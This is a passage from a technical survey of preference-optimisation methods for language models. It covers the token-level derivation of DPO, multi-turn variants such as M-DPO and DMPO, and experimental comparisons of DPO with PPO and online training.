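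Like Z(x), the renormalising sum is intractable. PEPO can still sample exactly by drawing an answer from one of the policies and accepting it with a probability that depends on how strongly the ensemble supports it. When the policies disagree more, PEPO rejects more answers and sampling takes longer. A faster version, which Barla and colleagues used for their main experiments, approximates this by applying the minimum token by token.

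They used the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark to measure how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss wasn't the best one. PEPO's win rate rose and held steady. At each method's best epoch, the win rates with Llama 3 (eight billion parameters) were 76.1 per cent for PEPO and 70.7 per cent for χPO. With Mistral (seven billion), they were 87.2 and 82.8 per cent. The training data were UltraFeedback, so χPO was tested under conditions where its guarantee doesn't hold.

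The theorem behind PEPO assumes conditions far from those in these experiments. It covers only tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable probability for every completion, and it requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of possible completions. For the roughly 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, it would also require more than 7,500 policies in the ensemble. Barla and colleagues used two or three, and found that a larger ensemble could do worse because each member is then trained on less data. PEPO also produces no single set of weights, so it suits the last stage of training but can't provide a model for another stage.

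Even together, these repairs don't fully solve the problem. Barla and colleagues point out that the proofs for χPO still assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy, which is the assumption that fails in the θ example. They list as an open problem a single guarantee that covers both general policy classes and data of unknown origin. Most developers who fine-tune a model on someone else's preference data face both conditions.

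More comparisons of the same kind would not help DPO in the θ example, which already assumes an unlimited number of them. The proofs here do not establish how often a large model ends up in a comparable position. Their constructions use three answers, very few parameters, and features, rewards and pair counts chosen by hand. A model with billions of parameters can express far more rewards, and the true reward might lie close enough to one of them for the pair counts to make little difference. The GPT-2 experiments show that the effect can appear in a real network that has been deliberately impaired, but its size in an ordinary training run would have to be measured.

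## Proofs about reading the same loss token by token

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss again with every token as a separate action. Their derivation shows that, for ordinary text, it is wrong to object that DPO can't deal with single tokens. That objection rests on DPO's original derivation, which was for whole completions. But the second derivation has its own conditions, which can fail when an agent talks to users or searches the web.

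### The derivation

In the token-level decision process, each token is an action a, taken in the state s formed by the prompt and the text so far, and it leads to the next state s′. Each token may earn a reward r(s, a), and the episode stops when the model writes an end marker. The policy should maximise the expected total, over all tokens, of

r(s, a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

This is the old objective with the KL penalty divided among the tokens.

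The problem is easiest to solve backwards. At the last token only one choice remains, so the optimal-policy formula applies directly. One token earlier, a choice brings its own reward and also leads to a state from which the model can earn more. Let V(s) be the value function, the reward still to be expected from s under the best policy, net of the penalty. It is zero once the text has ended. A token is then worth

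q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

and the optimal-policy formula, with q in place of the reward, gives

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ), where V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( q(s, a)/β ).

The equations for q and V together form the soft Bellman equation. It is "soft" because V(s) is a smoothed maximum. As β shrinks, V(s) approaches the q of the best token, and as β grows, it approaches the average q under the reference policy.

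Rafailov and colleagues fold β log π_ref into q and call the result Q. The policy is then a softmax of Q/β, which exponentiates each value and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. A language model turns its raw scores, the logits, into token probabilities in the same way. So every language model is the optimal policy for some token reward, with β times its logits as Q. This is a weak claim, since it holds even for a model that writes gibberish.

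Taking logarithms of the policy and substituting for q gives

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

A token's implicit reward is therefore its true reward plus the change in value it causes. This sum is the token's advantage under the optimal policy.

Now add this up over a completion. Every value in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign for the token that leads to the state and once with a minus sign for the token that leaves it. They all cancel. The value at the end is zero, so only the first one survives:

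Σ β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Σ r(s, a) − V(x).

V(x) is the β log Z(x) of the whole-answer derivation, and it again cancels when two completions are compared. The token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole completion, so the result is the unchanged DPO loss.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem in *From r to Q* states that for any token reward, some policy has log-ratios that produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy as that reward. Restricting the reward to log-ratios therefore loses no generality, however the true reward is spread over the tokens. The cancellation requires four conditions.

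- Both completions start from the same prompt. Otherwise the values of two different prompts remain in the equation.
- Both run to the end. If raters compare unfinished drafts by the reward earned so far, the value of the state where each draft stops remains too.
- The next state is the text plus the token, with no room for chance.
- Rewards add up undiscounted. Many reinforcement-learning systems multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below one. The plain sum of log-ratios would then fall short by (1 − γ) times the values of all the states along the way.

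The last condition fits normal practice with language models. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that when γ = 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the return from every token equals the final score. At γ = 0.99, the return from the first token of a 300-token answer would be only about 5 per cent of the final reward.

Earlier proofs that rewards and Q-functions correspond one-to-one needed a discount factor γ below one. Rafailov and colleagues don't need this condition because text only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state. If two rewards differ, then working back from the ends of all possible texts, one reaches a first token where they disagree. The values after that token are the same under both rewards, so the Q-values at that token must differ.

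### Two tokens, worked through

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either a or b. The reference policy is uniform, β is 1, and the only reward is 2 for the completion "aa", given at the end. If the first token is a, the value after it is log( (e² + 1)/2 ) ≈ 1.434. If the first token is b, the value is zero because no reward is possible. The value of the prompt is log( (e² + 3)/4 ) ≈ 0.954.

| Token | True reward | Value before | Value after | Implicit reward | Optimal probability |
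|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, first | 0 | 0.954 | 1.434 | 0.479 | 0.807 |
| a, after a | 2 | 1.434 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| b, after a | 0 | 1.434 | 0 | −1.434 | 0.119 |
| b, first | 0 | 0.954 | 0 | −0.954 | 0.193 |
| a or b, after b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The first a in "aa" gets an implicit reward of 0.479, although its true reward is 0, and the second gets 0.566 instead of 2. They sum to 1.046, which is the true total of 2 minus the 0.954 that cancels in every comparison. So the policy treats the tokens differently, even though the feedback was given only for whole answers.

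But other token rewards would have produced the same policy. Suppose that raters value an opening a at 1, a following a at 1, and a following b at −1. Or suppose that they value the opening a at 2, a following a at 0, and a following b at −2. In both cases "aa" totals 2 and every other completion totals 0, so the comparisons and the loss are the same, and DPO arrives at 0.479 and 0.566.

Reinforcement-learning researchers know this freedom as potential-based reward shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

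r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Any reward a token gains by reaching a state with high potential is subtracted from the next token's reward. Setting Φ to 1 after an opening a, and to 0 elsewhere, produces the first alternative above, and setting it to 2 produces the second. Rafailov and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell with proving in 1999 that such changes do not affect the optimal policy. The new part of Rafailov and colleagues' theorem is that the preferences also stay the same. DPO's implicit reward is the version with Φ = V, the only one in which the rewards are the log-ratios of a policy.

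The theorem therefore can't show which token a rater liked. Even unlimited comparisons of finished answers determine only each answer's total reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The split between tokens also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy followed an opening "a" with another "a" 99 per cent of the time, the same true reward would give implicit rewards of 0.565 for the first token and 0.009 for the second. Almost all the credit moves to the first token because the reference policy would nearly always have added the second anyway. Similarly, a brilliant idea in a proof would get most of the credit and the routine algebra after it very little, which is sensible but doesn't show which steps the rater valued.

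The theorem also does not guarantee that a given data set contains enough information to identify the optimal policy. Suppose that raters compare only "aa" with "bb". The loss is at its minimum whenever the implicit rewards of these two completions differ by 2. A policy that opens with "a" 88.1 per cent of the time and then picks its second token at random meets this condition. It writes the worthless "ab" as often as "aa", and its mean reward is 0.88, against 1.42 for the optimal policy. The data lack a comparison that isolates the second token, such as "aa" against "ab". Rafailov and colleagues accept that the data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones. Experiments are needed to establish whether trained models assign credit well.

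### Why token values are harder to learn than scores

A reward model for the two-token task needs to learn only that "aa" is worth 2. A policy needs the value of the state after an opening "a", which is 1.434 and depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. With the 99 per cent reference policy, this value rises to 1.991, even though the raters' preferences are unchanged.

Shi and colleagues generalise this point in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. The reward model only has to approximate the score of a finished answer, whereas the policy has to represent q at every token. Each q depends on the q-values of all possible next tokens, weighted by the reference policy, and so on to the end of the text, so judging a partial answer is harder than scoring a finished one. They conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the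 same size, which they see as one reason developers get acceptable results from small reward models but not from very small policies. In their two-token task with sparse weights, the same dependence between tokens led to a difference in the number of samples needed.

Explicit-reward training still has this difficulty, because it also produces a policy, and the best policy has the same token values whichever method finds it. But DPO learns these values from the labelled comparisons alone, while reinforcement learning can also learn from new completions scored by the reward model. The argument is therefore strongest where labels are scarce and there is a short rule for judging finished answers.

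### When the environment replies by chance

An agent that uses tools or talks to people adds text that it didn't write. If the same action can bring different replies, the worth of an action depends on the average over them:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ].

The log-ratio of an action now contains this average, while the episode continues from the state that actually came up. The two no longer cancel. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out what remains:

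total reward = Σ β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + V(x) + Σ ( V(s′) − E[ V(s′) ] ).

The last sum measures luck, and is positive if the replies were better than the agent could expect and negative if they were worse. V(x) still cancels in a comparison, but the luck term remains because each episode has its own.

A small example shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose an agent can either guess an answer, for a guaranteed reward of 1, or run a search that succeeds one time in four, with a reward of 8 for success and 0 for failure. The episode then ends. Searching has an expected reward of 2, so with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy searches 73 per cent of the time.

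If Bradley–Terry raters compare episodes in which the agent searched with episodes in which it guessed, a successful search wins 99.9 per cent of its comparisons and a failed one wins 27 per cent. Since three searches in four fail, searching wins only 45 per cent overall. DPO fits this win rate, so the trained policy searches 45 per cent of the time, which is less than before training. The mean reward falls from 1.5 to 1.45, whereas the optimal policy achieves 1.73.

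The luck in this example is +6 for a success and −2 for a failure, which averages out to zero. But it enters the loss through the logistic function, where a seven-point lead counts for little more than a four-point one. The errors therefore don't average out, and more comparisons only make DPO more likely to settle on the wrong answer. A reward model avoids this bias because it scores the whole episode, including the reply. It can learn the values 8, 0 and 1 (up to a constant), and reinforcement learning then runs the search many times and averages the results. This requires an environment in which the agent can search many times.

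Xiong and colleagues also show that, with a probability of at least 90 per cent, the size of the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the values after each reply. If there are four replies and the value after each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound is 4 points of reward. Slight randomness therefore does little harm, but its effect accumulates over a long conversation.

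### Losses for several turns

Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a task without luck. Their agents solve maths problems by writing code and reading its output. What the agent has written so far fully determines that output, so the luck term is zero. Their multi-turn loss, M-DPO, is the DPO loss summed over the agent's own tokens, with the interpreter's output masked out. Some earlier attempts had treated that output as if the model had written it.

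One can also derive M-DPO by putting the probability of the whole episode into the ordinary DPO loss. The probabilities of the tool's replies are the same under the policy and the reference policy, so they cancel. This can be misleading, because they also cancel when the replies are random, and the resulting formula is then wrong. Xiong and colleagues state that M-DPO is valid only for deterministic replies, and that it is biased if a person or another language model supplies them.

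The method does improve models where it applies. After several rounds of training on fresh samples with M-DPO or a related loss, a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on the harder MATH set. These gains are measured against a model with supervised fine-tuning only, so they don't show how the loss compares with an explicit reward.

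For random replies, Xiong and colleagues propose training a value network, using it to estimate the luck in each episode, and adding the estimate to the loss as a margin. This would work exactly in the search example. The true gap between searching and guessing is 1, and adding the luck gives 7 for a successful search and −1 for a failed one, which are the reward gaps the raters responded to. But DPO was supposed to make a value network unnecessary, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that using one blurs the line between direct methods and reinforcement learning. They left the method for future work. They prove a guarantee for environments with unknown, random replies, but only for a version of their algorithm that explicitly estimates both the reward and the environment's behaviour and then plans with those estimates.

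Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty instead. They argue that the partition function can't cancel over several turns because it depends on the state at each turn. This is too pessimistic for deterministic replies, as the telescoping sum shows, but their concern is reasonable when replies are random.

Their method, DMPO, penalises drift in the state-action occupancy, which is how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later turns discounted. The optimal occupancy has the familiar form, the reference occupancy times exp(r/β), divided by a single constant Z for all states. An episode of T turns then contributes log Z several times over, and the number depends on T. DMPO divides each episode's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights, so that winner and loser contribute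 log Z exactly once and it cancels. In the final loss, the log-ratio of turn t, counting from zero, has the weight

γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T).

For five turns and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16.

The cancellation requires two assumptions. The first is that raters judge episodes by their average discounted reward per turn rather than the total, so that ten turns worth 1 each are no better than two. The second is that some policy can produce the optimal occupancy, which is often false. In the search example, exp(r/β) would require far more successful searches, and the agent can't have those without also having three times as many failures. Shi, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and call DMPO an approximation in such environments.

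Tests of DMPO with seven-billion-parameter models show modest gains. With Llama 2, the average reward on a simulated shopping site was 0.666 for DMPO and 0.641 for DPO. On familiar household tasks in a text-based simulator, DPO scored higher, with 0.474 against DMPO's 0.433. The losing episodes in these runs contained many repeated actions and meaningless words, and DMPO did best with a small γ, which nearly removes the late turns from the loss. Part of the gain may therefore come from ignoring noise, which can be explained without the theory about occupancy.

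### How far the token reading makes DPO general

Rafailov and colleagues are much more optimistic. They argue that if DPO can represent any token reward, it should suit problems well beyond single answers, including multi-turn conversations, web-browsing agents, and systems that combine several models. They suggest that training on an agent's full episodes could teach it the best way to explore.

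Their strongest example is a system in which one model rewrites a user's request and a second, a diffusion model, turns it into an image by removing noise step by step. The image depends heavily on chance, but the derivation still holds because all the randomness comes from models in training, whose choices appear in the log-ratios, and each choice fixes the next state. The derivation does not cover a user's reply, which might vary with mood, because no log-ratio accounts for it. The same is true of any random choice made by a person or system outside the training run. A search engine causes no problem if it always returns the same page for the same query.

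The token reading has practical uses within that boundary. The telescoping sum also works for a partial text if one keeps the value at the stopping point. Searching for the most probable continuation under an optimal policy is therefore the same as searching for the highest sum of the reward so far, the value of what remains and the reference policy's log-probability. This lets developers search without training a separate value network. Rafailov and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Keeping the five most probable partial texts at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent. With more than five, the summaries became far too long and the win rate fell, as one would expect from a search that exploits errors in the learned reward.

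Later methods use the token reading to add finer feedback. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) multiply each token's log-ratio by a score for the sentence that contains it, which they describe as adjusting β from place to place. The sum still telescopes if β depends only on the text so far, but a sentence's score depends on words the model has yet to choose, so the values no longer cancel exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover 2D-DPO, which is a plausible heuristic that needs experiments to show whether it works.

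## Training comparisons between direct methods and explicit reward optimisation

The proofs show when DPO and explicit-reward training can produce different policies, but not how large the difference is in an ordinary training run. Researchers measure it by training the same model both ways. DPO did better in the earliest comparison, but PPO or other training on fresh samples has done better in most later ones. The disagreement is hard to settle because the two methods differ in several ways, and most experiments change more than one of them at a time.

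### DPO's early lead

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In one, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and also picked the preferred text in every training pair. The comparison covered 22 training runs of DPO, PPO and some simpler methods at various settings. DPO beat PPO at every level of drift from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so a badly fitted reward model can't explain the result.

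In a comparison on summarising Reddit posts, DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned six-billion-parameter GPT-J model, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against human-written ones. DPO won 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO won 57 per cent, each at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. At high temperatures PPO could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's performance fell much less. Human raters who saw the two methods' summaries side by side preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. On the same question, GPT-4's ranking reversed with its instructions. It chose DPO's summary 54 per cent of the time when asked for concise summaries, but only 47 per cent when the instructions didn't mention length.

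Rafailov and colleagues also tested the DPO and PPO summarisers on news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time, and PPO's did so 26 per cent of the time.

The dialogue result is weaker evidence than the other two because it does not compare DPO with a working PPO model. The only PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tested for dialogue was one published by other developers, and they found no prompt or temperature that made it better than the base model. As a stand-in, they drew 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this stand-in.

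### PPO after heavy tuning

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led academic benchmarks when the best-known commercial chatbots of the time used PPO. They tuned PPO carefully and compared it with DPO and iterative DPO. In each round, iterative DPO forms new preference pairs from the model's new answers, with a reward model or an automatic test picking the winners. The dialogue and safety runs below used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and the programming runs used Code Llama with 34 billion.

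| Task and measure | Fine-tuning only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from an outside reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF: safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF: helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, easiest problems: solved within five programs | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests: solved within ten submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

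The dialogue task used the same Anthropic data as the DPO paper, but with a working PPO model. When GPT-4 compared answers directly, PPO beat DPO in 42 per cent of cases and lost in 30 per cent. Against iterative DPO, it won in 36 per cent and lost in 28 per cent.

On SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers labelled separately for helpfulness and safety, DPO's results depended heavily on the source of its data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, PPO reached 99.5 per cent safe answers and DPO only 55.4 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on SafeRLHF's safe answers before applying DPO raised DPO's figure to 71.8 per cent. Removing the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8 per cent, but made the answers much less helpful. Four rounds of iterative DPO then matched PPO on safety, but not on helpfulness. After the same extra fine-tuning on safe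 answers, PPO scored 4.47 for helpfulness and iterative DPO scored −2.96. Both methods used fresh answers and a learned reward, so the remaining gap must come from something else, such as the update rule or how often the answers were refreshed.

On the programming tasks, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. For CodeContests, DPO was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the data set. After one pass over them, the model produced many meaningless fragments of code and scored zero, whereas fine-tuning alone solved 15.2 per cent of the problems. We can't judge from this failed run how good DPO could be on the task. Iterative DPO was also at a disadvantage on APPS. When none of the model's five attempts at a problem was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the data set as the winner, so only the losing program in those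 pairs was the model's own. DPO can work with automatic checking, since Xiong and colleagues improved maths scores over several rounds of a similar procedure.

Xu and colleagues gave PPO an advantage outside the standard objective by letting its reference policy move slowly towards the policy being trained, which loosens the penalty on drift as training goes on. Their PPO was therefore solving a slightly different problem from the one for which DPO has an exact solution.

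### The same labels on five data sets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison and found a smaller gap between the two methods. Both methods started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and used the same labelled pairs. PPO's reward model also had 13 billion parameters. They scored each model by its average over 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Tülu 2 scored 56.8 before preference training.

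| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO every time, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. But the choice of data mattered far more. When Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on 14 data sets, its average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. On the Anthropic dialogue data, where Xu and colleagues found a clear lead for PPO, the two methods scored almost the same on these benchmarks.

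The gap between PPO and DPO also varies widely by skill. PPO was better at programming on all five data sets, by 2.9 points on average, and worse at truthfulness on four of them. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote between the answers of two chatbots and don't seem to penalise toxic ones. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four data sets, PPO was 0.2 points behind DPO in safety on average. PPO's 1.3-point lead in reasoning may be because the PPO models were much more likely to write out their working before answering.

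Although the two runs used the same labels, PPO also trained on text that the model generated during training, and it used more computation. If PPO gains 0.7 points, the gain could come from the newly generated text, the reward model that scored it, or the policy-gradient update.

### Fresh samples and an explicit reward

A method can use online training without a reward model, or the reverse, but researchers often treat the two as the same thing when they explain PPO's lead.

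| Training | Who writes the answers | Who judges them | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Usually other models, in advance | Raters, in advance | DPO loss |
| DPO on the policy's own answers | The policy | A person or a language model | DPO loss |
| Online DPO with a reward model | The policy | The reward model | DPO loss |
| PPO | The policy | The reward model or a test | Policy gradient |

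In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both kinds of training so that the update rule would be the same. The offline policy was trained on a fixed set of pairs, and the online policy on its own samples, ranked by a preference model trained on those same pairs. They ran the comparison on four data sets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena votes, with models from Google's T5 family, and evaluated the results with a separate "golden" preference model.

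Online and offline training both improved the policy for a while, then made it worse as it drifted further from its starting point. At equal drift, the online policy was generally better, and its best checkpoint beat the best offline checkpoint on all four data sets. The lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues searched over many settings for the offline runs and used a single fixed setting for the online ones, so poor offline tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. They compared the runs at equal drift but not at equal computation, and online runs need more computation.

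They then looked for the cause of the gap between online and offline training. Neither wider coverage of possible answers nor the quality of the answers in the fixed data explained it convincingly. The gap remained with a loss that doesn't contrast winners with losers, and with a larger policy. Offline policies were better than online ones at telling which of two answers was preferred, yet they wrote worse answers. Offline training improved most reliably when it used pairs close to what the starting policy would write, which imitates the first stage of online training.

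These experiments show that a direct loss can capture much of the benefit of online training without a policy gradient. They don't separate the effect of fresh samples from that of an explicit reward, because the online policy had both.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used DPO both offline and online to train Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same preference pairs used offline, starting from the same checkpoint and adding a single layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a new pair. They did this once for the whole data set instead of resampling as the policy changed. Both versions used the same loss, settings and number of training steps.

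With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, by 10 to 12 percentage points in one series of runs. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass over the original pairs did. The choice of judge can't explain the advantage, because the online policy also scored better on a measure of fit to the preference data that includes the penalty on drift. Swamy and colleagues had tuned offline DPO extensively, and it scored well above earlier published results.

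In a variant of this experiment, the original pairs came from the starting policy itself, and GPT-4o chose the winners. Offline DPO on these pairs did about as well as online DPO from the same starting policy. Labelling the samples with a reward model gave no advantage over labelling them with GPT-4o, so most of the first-round gain in the main experiment probably came from the source of the samples. But another round of online DPO, starting from the trained policy, still brought an improvement. The reward model was useful here because it could label new samples from the changed policy without more labels from GPT-4o.

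### Why a detour through a reward model should not help

The improvement from that further round is puzzling because the reward model's only information about the raters comes from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and the policy's own samples contain none. Fitting a reward model can at best preserve the information in those comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues formalise this as a theorem. They treat the log-probability that a policy gives to a completion, log π(y|x), as that policy's reward. They assume that the reward models available for explicit-reward training are exactly the rewards defined in this way by the available policies. The simplest version has no reference policy, sets β to 1, and uses reinforcement learning to maximise expected reward plus entropy, a bonus for spreading probability over many answers.

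- Fitting the reward model means finding the function that makes the raters' choices most probable. Fitting the policy directly means maximising the same probability over the same set of functions. Both therefore find the same function, r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y|x), where π̂ is the directly fitted policy.

- Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy for r̂. By the optimal-policy formula with a uniform reference, that policy is proportional to exp(r̂(x, y)), which is just π̂(y|x). Its probabilities already add up to one, and π̂ is one of the available policies, so reinforcement learning returns π̂.

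The result holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers, because it concerns only which function fits the data best. It assumes that each step has a unique solution and finds it exactly. A second version includes the reference policy and shows that DPO and explicit-reward training coincide, on the further assumption that the network can represent the policies that would be best if it had no limits. Shi and colleagues found the same tie when policies and reward models are equally limited.

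SPIN trains on fresh samples without judging their quality, always treating a human demonstration as the winner and the model's own sample as the loser. Swamy and colleagues also prove that if the loss is linear, SPIN's average update is identical to ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, because lowering the probability of samples drawn from the policy itself has an average effect of zero.

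### Explanations that the experiments count against

Online DPO performs better in practice, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail. Swamy and colleagues test several candidates on the same summarisation task.

The policy's win rate barely changed when it also generated summaries for the posts in the fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the training set. This counts against the idea that fresh samples, which add no information about the raters, help by making the optimisation easier. If they did, more of them should help further.

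Another explanation for the gap between DPO and online methods is that DPO controls drift from the reference policy poorly, as Song and colleagues' coverage theorem suggests. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. But both versions in their experiment used the same penalty, and in earlier work, adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO did not fully close the gap.

A reward model might also make better use of varied data, such as the original comparisons, which include answers from many policies. The variant with pairs from a single policy tests this possibility, and the further online round still helped with that variant.

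Finally, reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar answers. In these experiments, an ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a policy's log-probabilities did, and adding DPO's reference policy made the predictions even worse. The three ranked in the same order when Swamy and colleagues used them to pick the best of many samples. However, they think this difference in generalisation also needs explaining, because all three started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs.

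### A simple reward narrows the search

Their own explanation starts from the observation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing the route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, a reward model can learn to judge answers from a limited number of comparisons, even when it is as large as the policy.

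Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that simple rule. This procedure searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all the policies the network can represent. Many of those fit the comparisons equally well but are not optimal for any simple reward, so DPO is more likely to select the wrong policy when data is limited.

Swamy and colleagues prove that if DPO-style fitting could be restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, it would find the same policy as explicit-reward training. They assume that reinforcement learning optimises the reward without loss, and that the restricted policy's log-probabilities themselves form a simple reward. Nobody knows how to impose this restriction directly, so they see reinforcement learning as the most convenient way to do it.

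This is consistent with the correspondence between rewards and policies on which DPO is based. It arises from the difficulty of learning token values, which DPO has to learn from the comparisons alone but reinforcement learning can derive from the reward.

There is some direct evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many samples about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

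If the hypothesis is right, online training should also lose its advantage when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tried two ways of making these tasks equally hard.

One experiment used two-word summaries to make the writing easier. With so few tokens, the model has little to plan, and the best policy can be read almost directly from the reward. In this setting, a round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point.

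In the other experiment, they made judging harder by replacing the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary of the same post. The simplest accurate judge would have to know the reference summary for every post, and a model that knew those could write them out. Online DPO brought no improvement here. Offline DPO still had room to improve, since a second pass over its data raised the score slightly.

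Both results are consistent with the hypothesis but could have other explanations. A model that writes two-word summaries at a low sampling temperature will probably produce nearly the same summary 25 times, leaving the reward model little to choose between. A reward model that can't infer the reference summaries will give poor labels, so any theory in which online training depends on a good reward model also predicts the ROUGE-L result. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were also the best and worst of 25 samples from the starting policy, an advantage that only the online policy had in the main experiment.

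The advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons, since the data would then determine every choice the policy has to make. Swamy and colleagues tested this by training on different fractions of their 92,900 comparisons and found a roughly constant gap. They argue that even the full set is far too small to show the effect. That may be right, but it means the test could hardly have counted against their hypothesis. They also expect a larger gap on tasks that need long planning, such as conversations over many turns, but they did not test such tasks. Other researchers have since challenged the hypothesis by testing the implicit reward itself.

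### How far tuning can move the result

PPO has many more settings than DPO, and Xu and colleagues measured the effect of some of them. On the easiest APPS problems, their basic version of PPO solved only 18.0 per cent, compared with 38.6 per cent for fine-tuning alone and 34.2 per cent for iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantages to a common range raised PPO's result to 38.1 per cent, a larger batch raised it to 42.3, and the moving reference policy raised it to 44.4. A researcher who had stopped at the basic version would have concluded that DPO was far better. These settings hardly mattered on the dialogue task, where the basic version already scored 0.706, against 0.678 for iterative DPO.

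A win is stronger evidence when the losing method was better tuned. Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both found that online training beat offline training even though the offline side was better tuned. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO on film reviews even though they gave PPO the true reward and extra tuning, but that result comes from one small model on one easy task. Their summarisation result is harder to interpret because they barely tuned DPO but also found PPO unusually sensitive to the sampling temperature.

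### Better reward models and larger policies

An explicit reward lets developers score answers with a model larger than the policy. Ivison and colleagues replaced their reward model with one of 70 billion parameters, trained on the same UltraFeedback labels. When they used it to pick the best of 16 answers, the score rose 10.3 points above the starting model's, compared with 5.8 for the smaller reward model. After PPO training, the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Nearly all of this came from school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53 to 58 per cent. Another reward model, trained on a broader mixture of data, did much better on a standard test of reward models but produced a slightly worse policy. A disappointing PPO result may therefore reflect the difficulty of transferring what the reward model has learned to the policy, and developers can't predict the result from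 the reward model's test scores.

PPO can also use unlabelled prompts, and this worked well in a narrow case. With the 70-billion-parameter reward models and questions from the maths benchmark's training set, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before preference training to 62 per cent in the best run. The smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse on prompts outside its training data. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, Ivison and colleagues measured 64.1 for DPO and 65.8 for PPO with the large reward model. Adding maths and programming questions to PPO's prompts lowered its score to 58.9, below both DPO and the model before preference training, which scored 61.3.

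Policy size has a visible effect in the APPS results, which give the share of the easiest problems solved.

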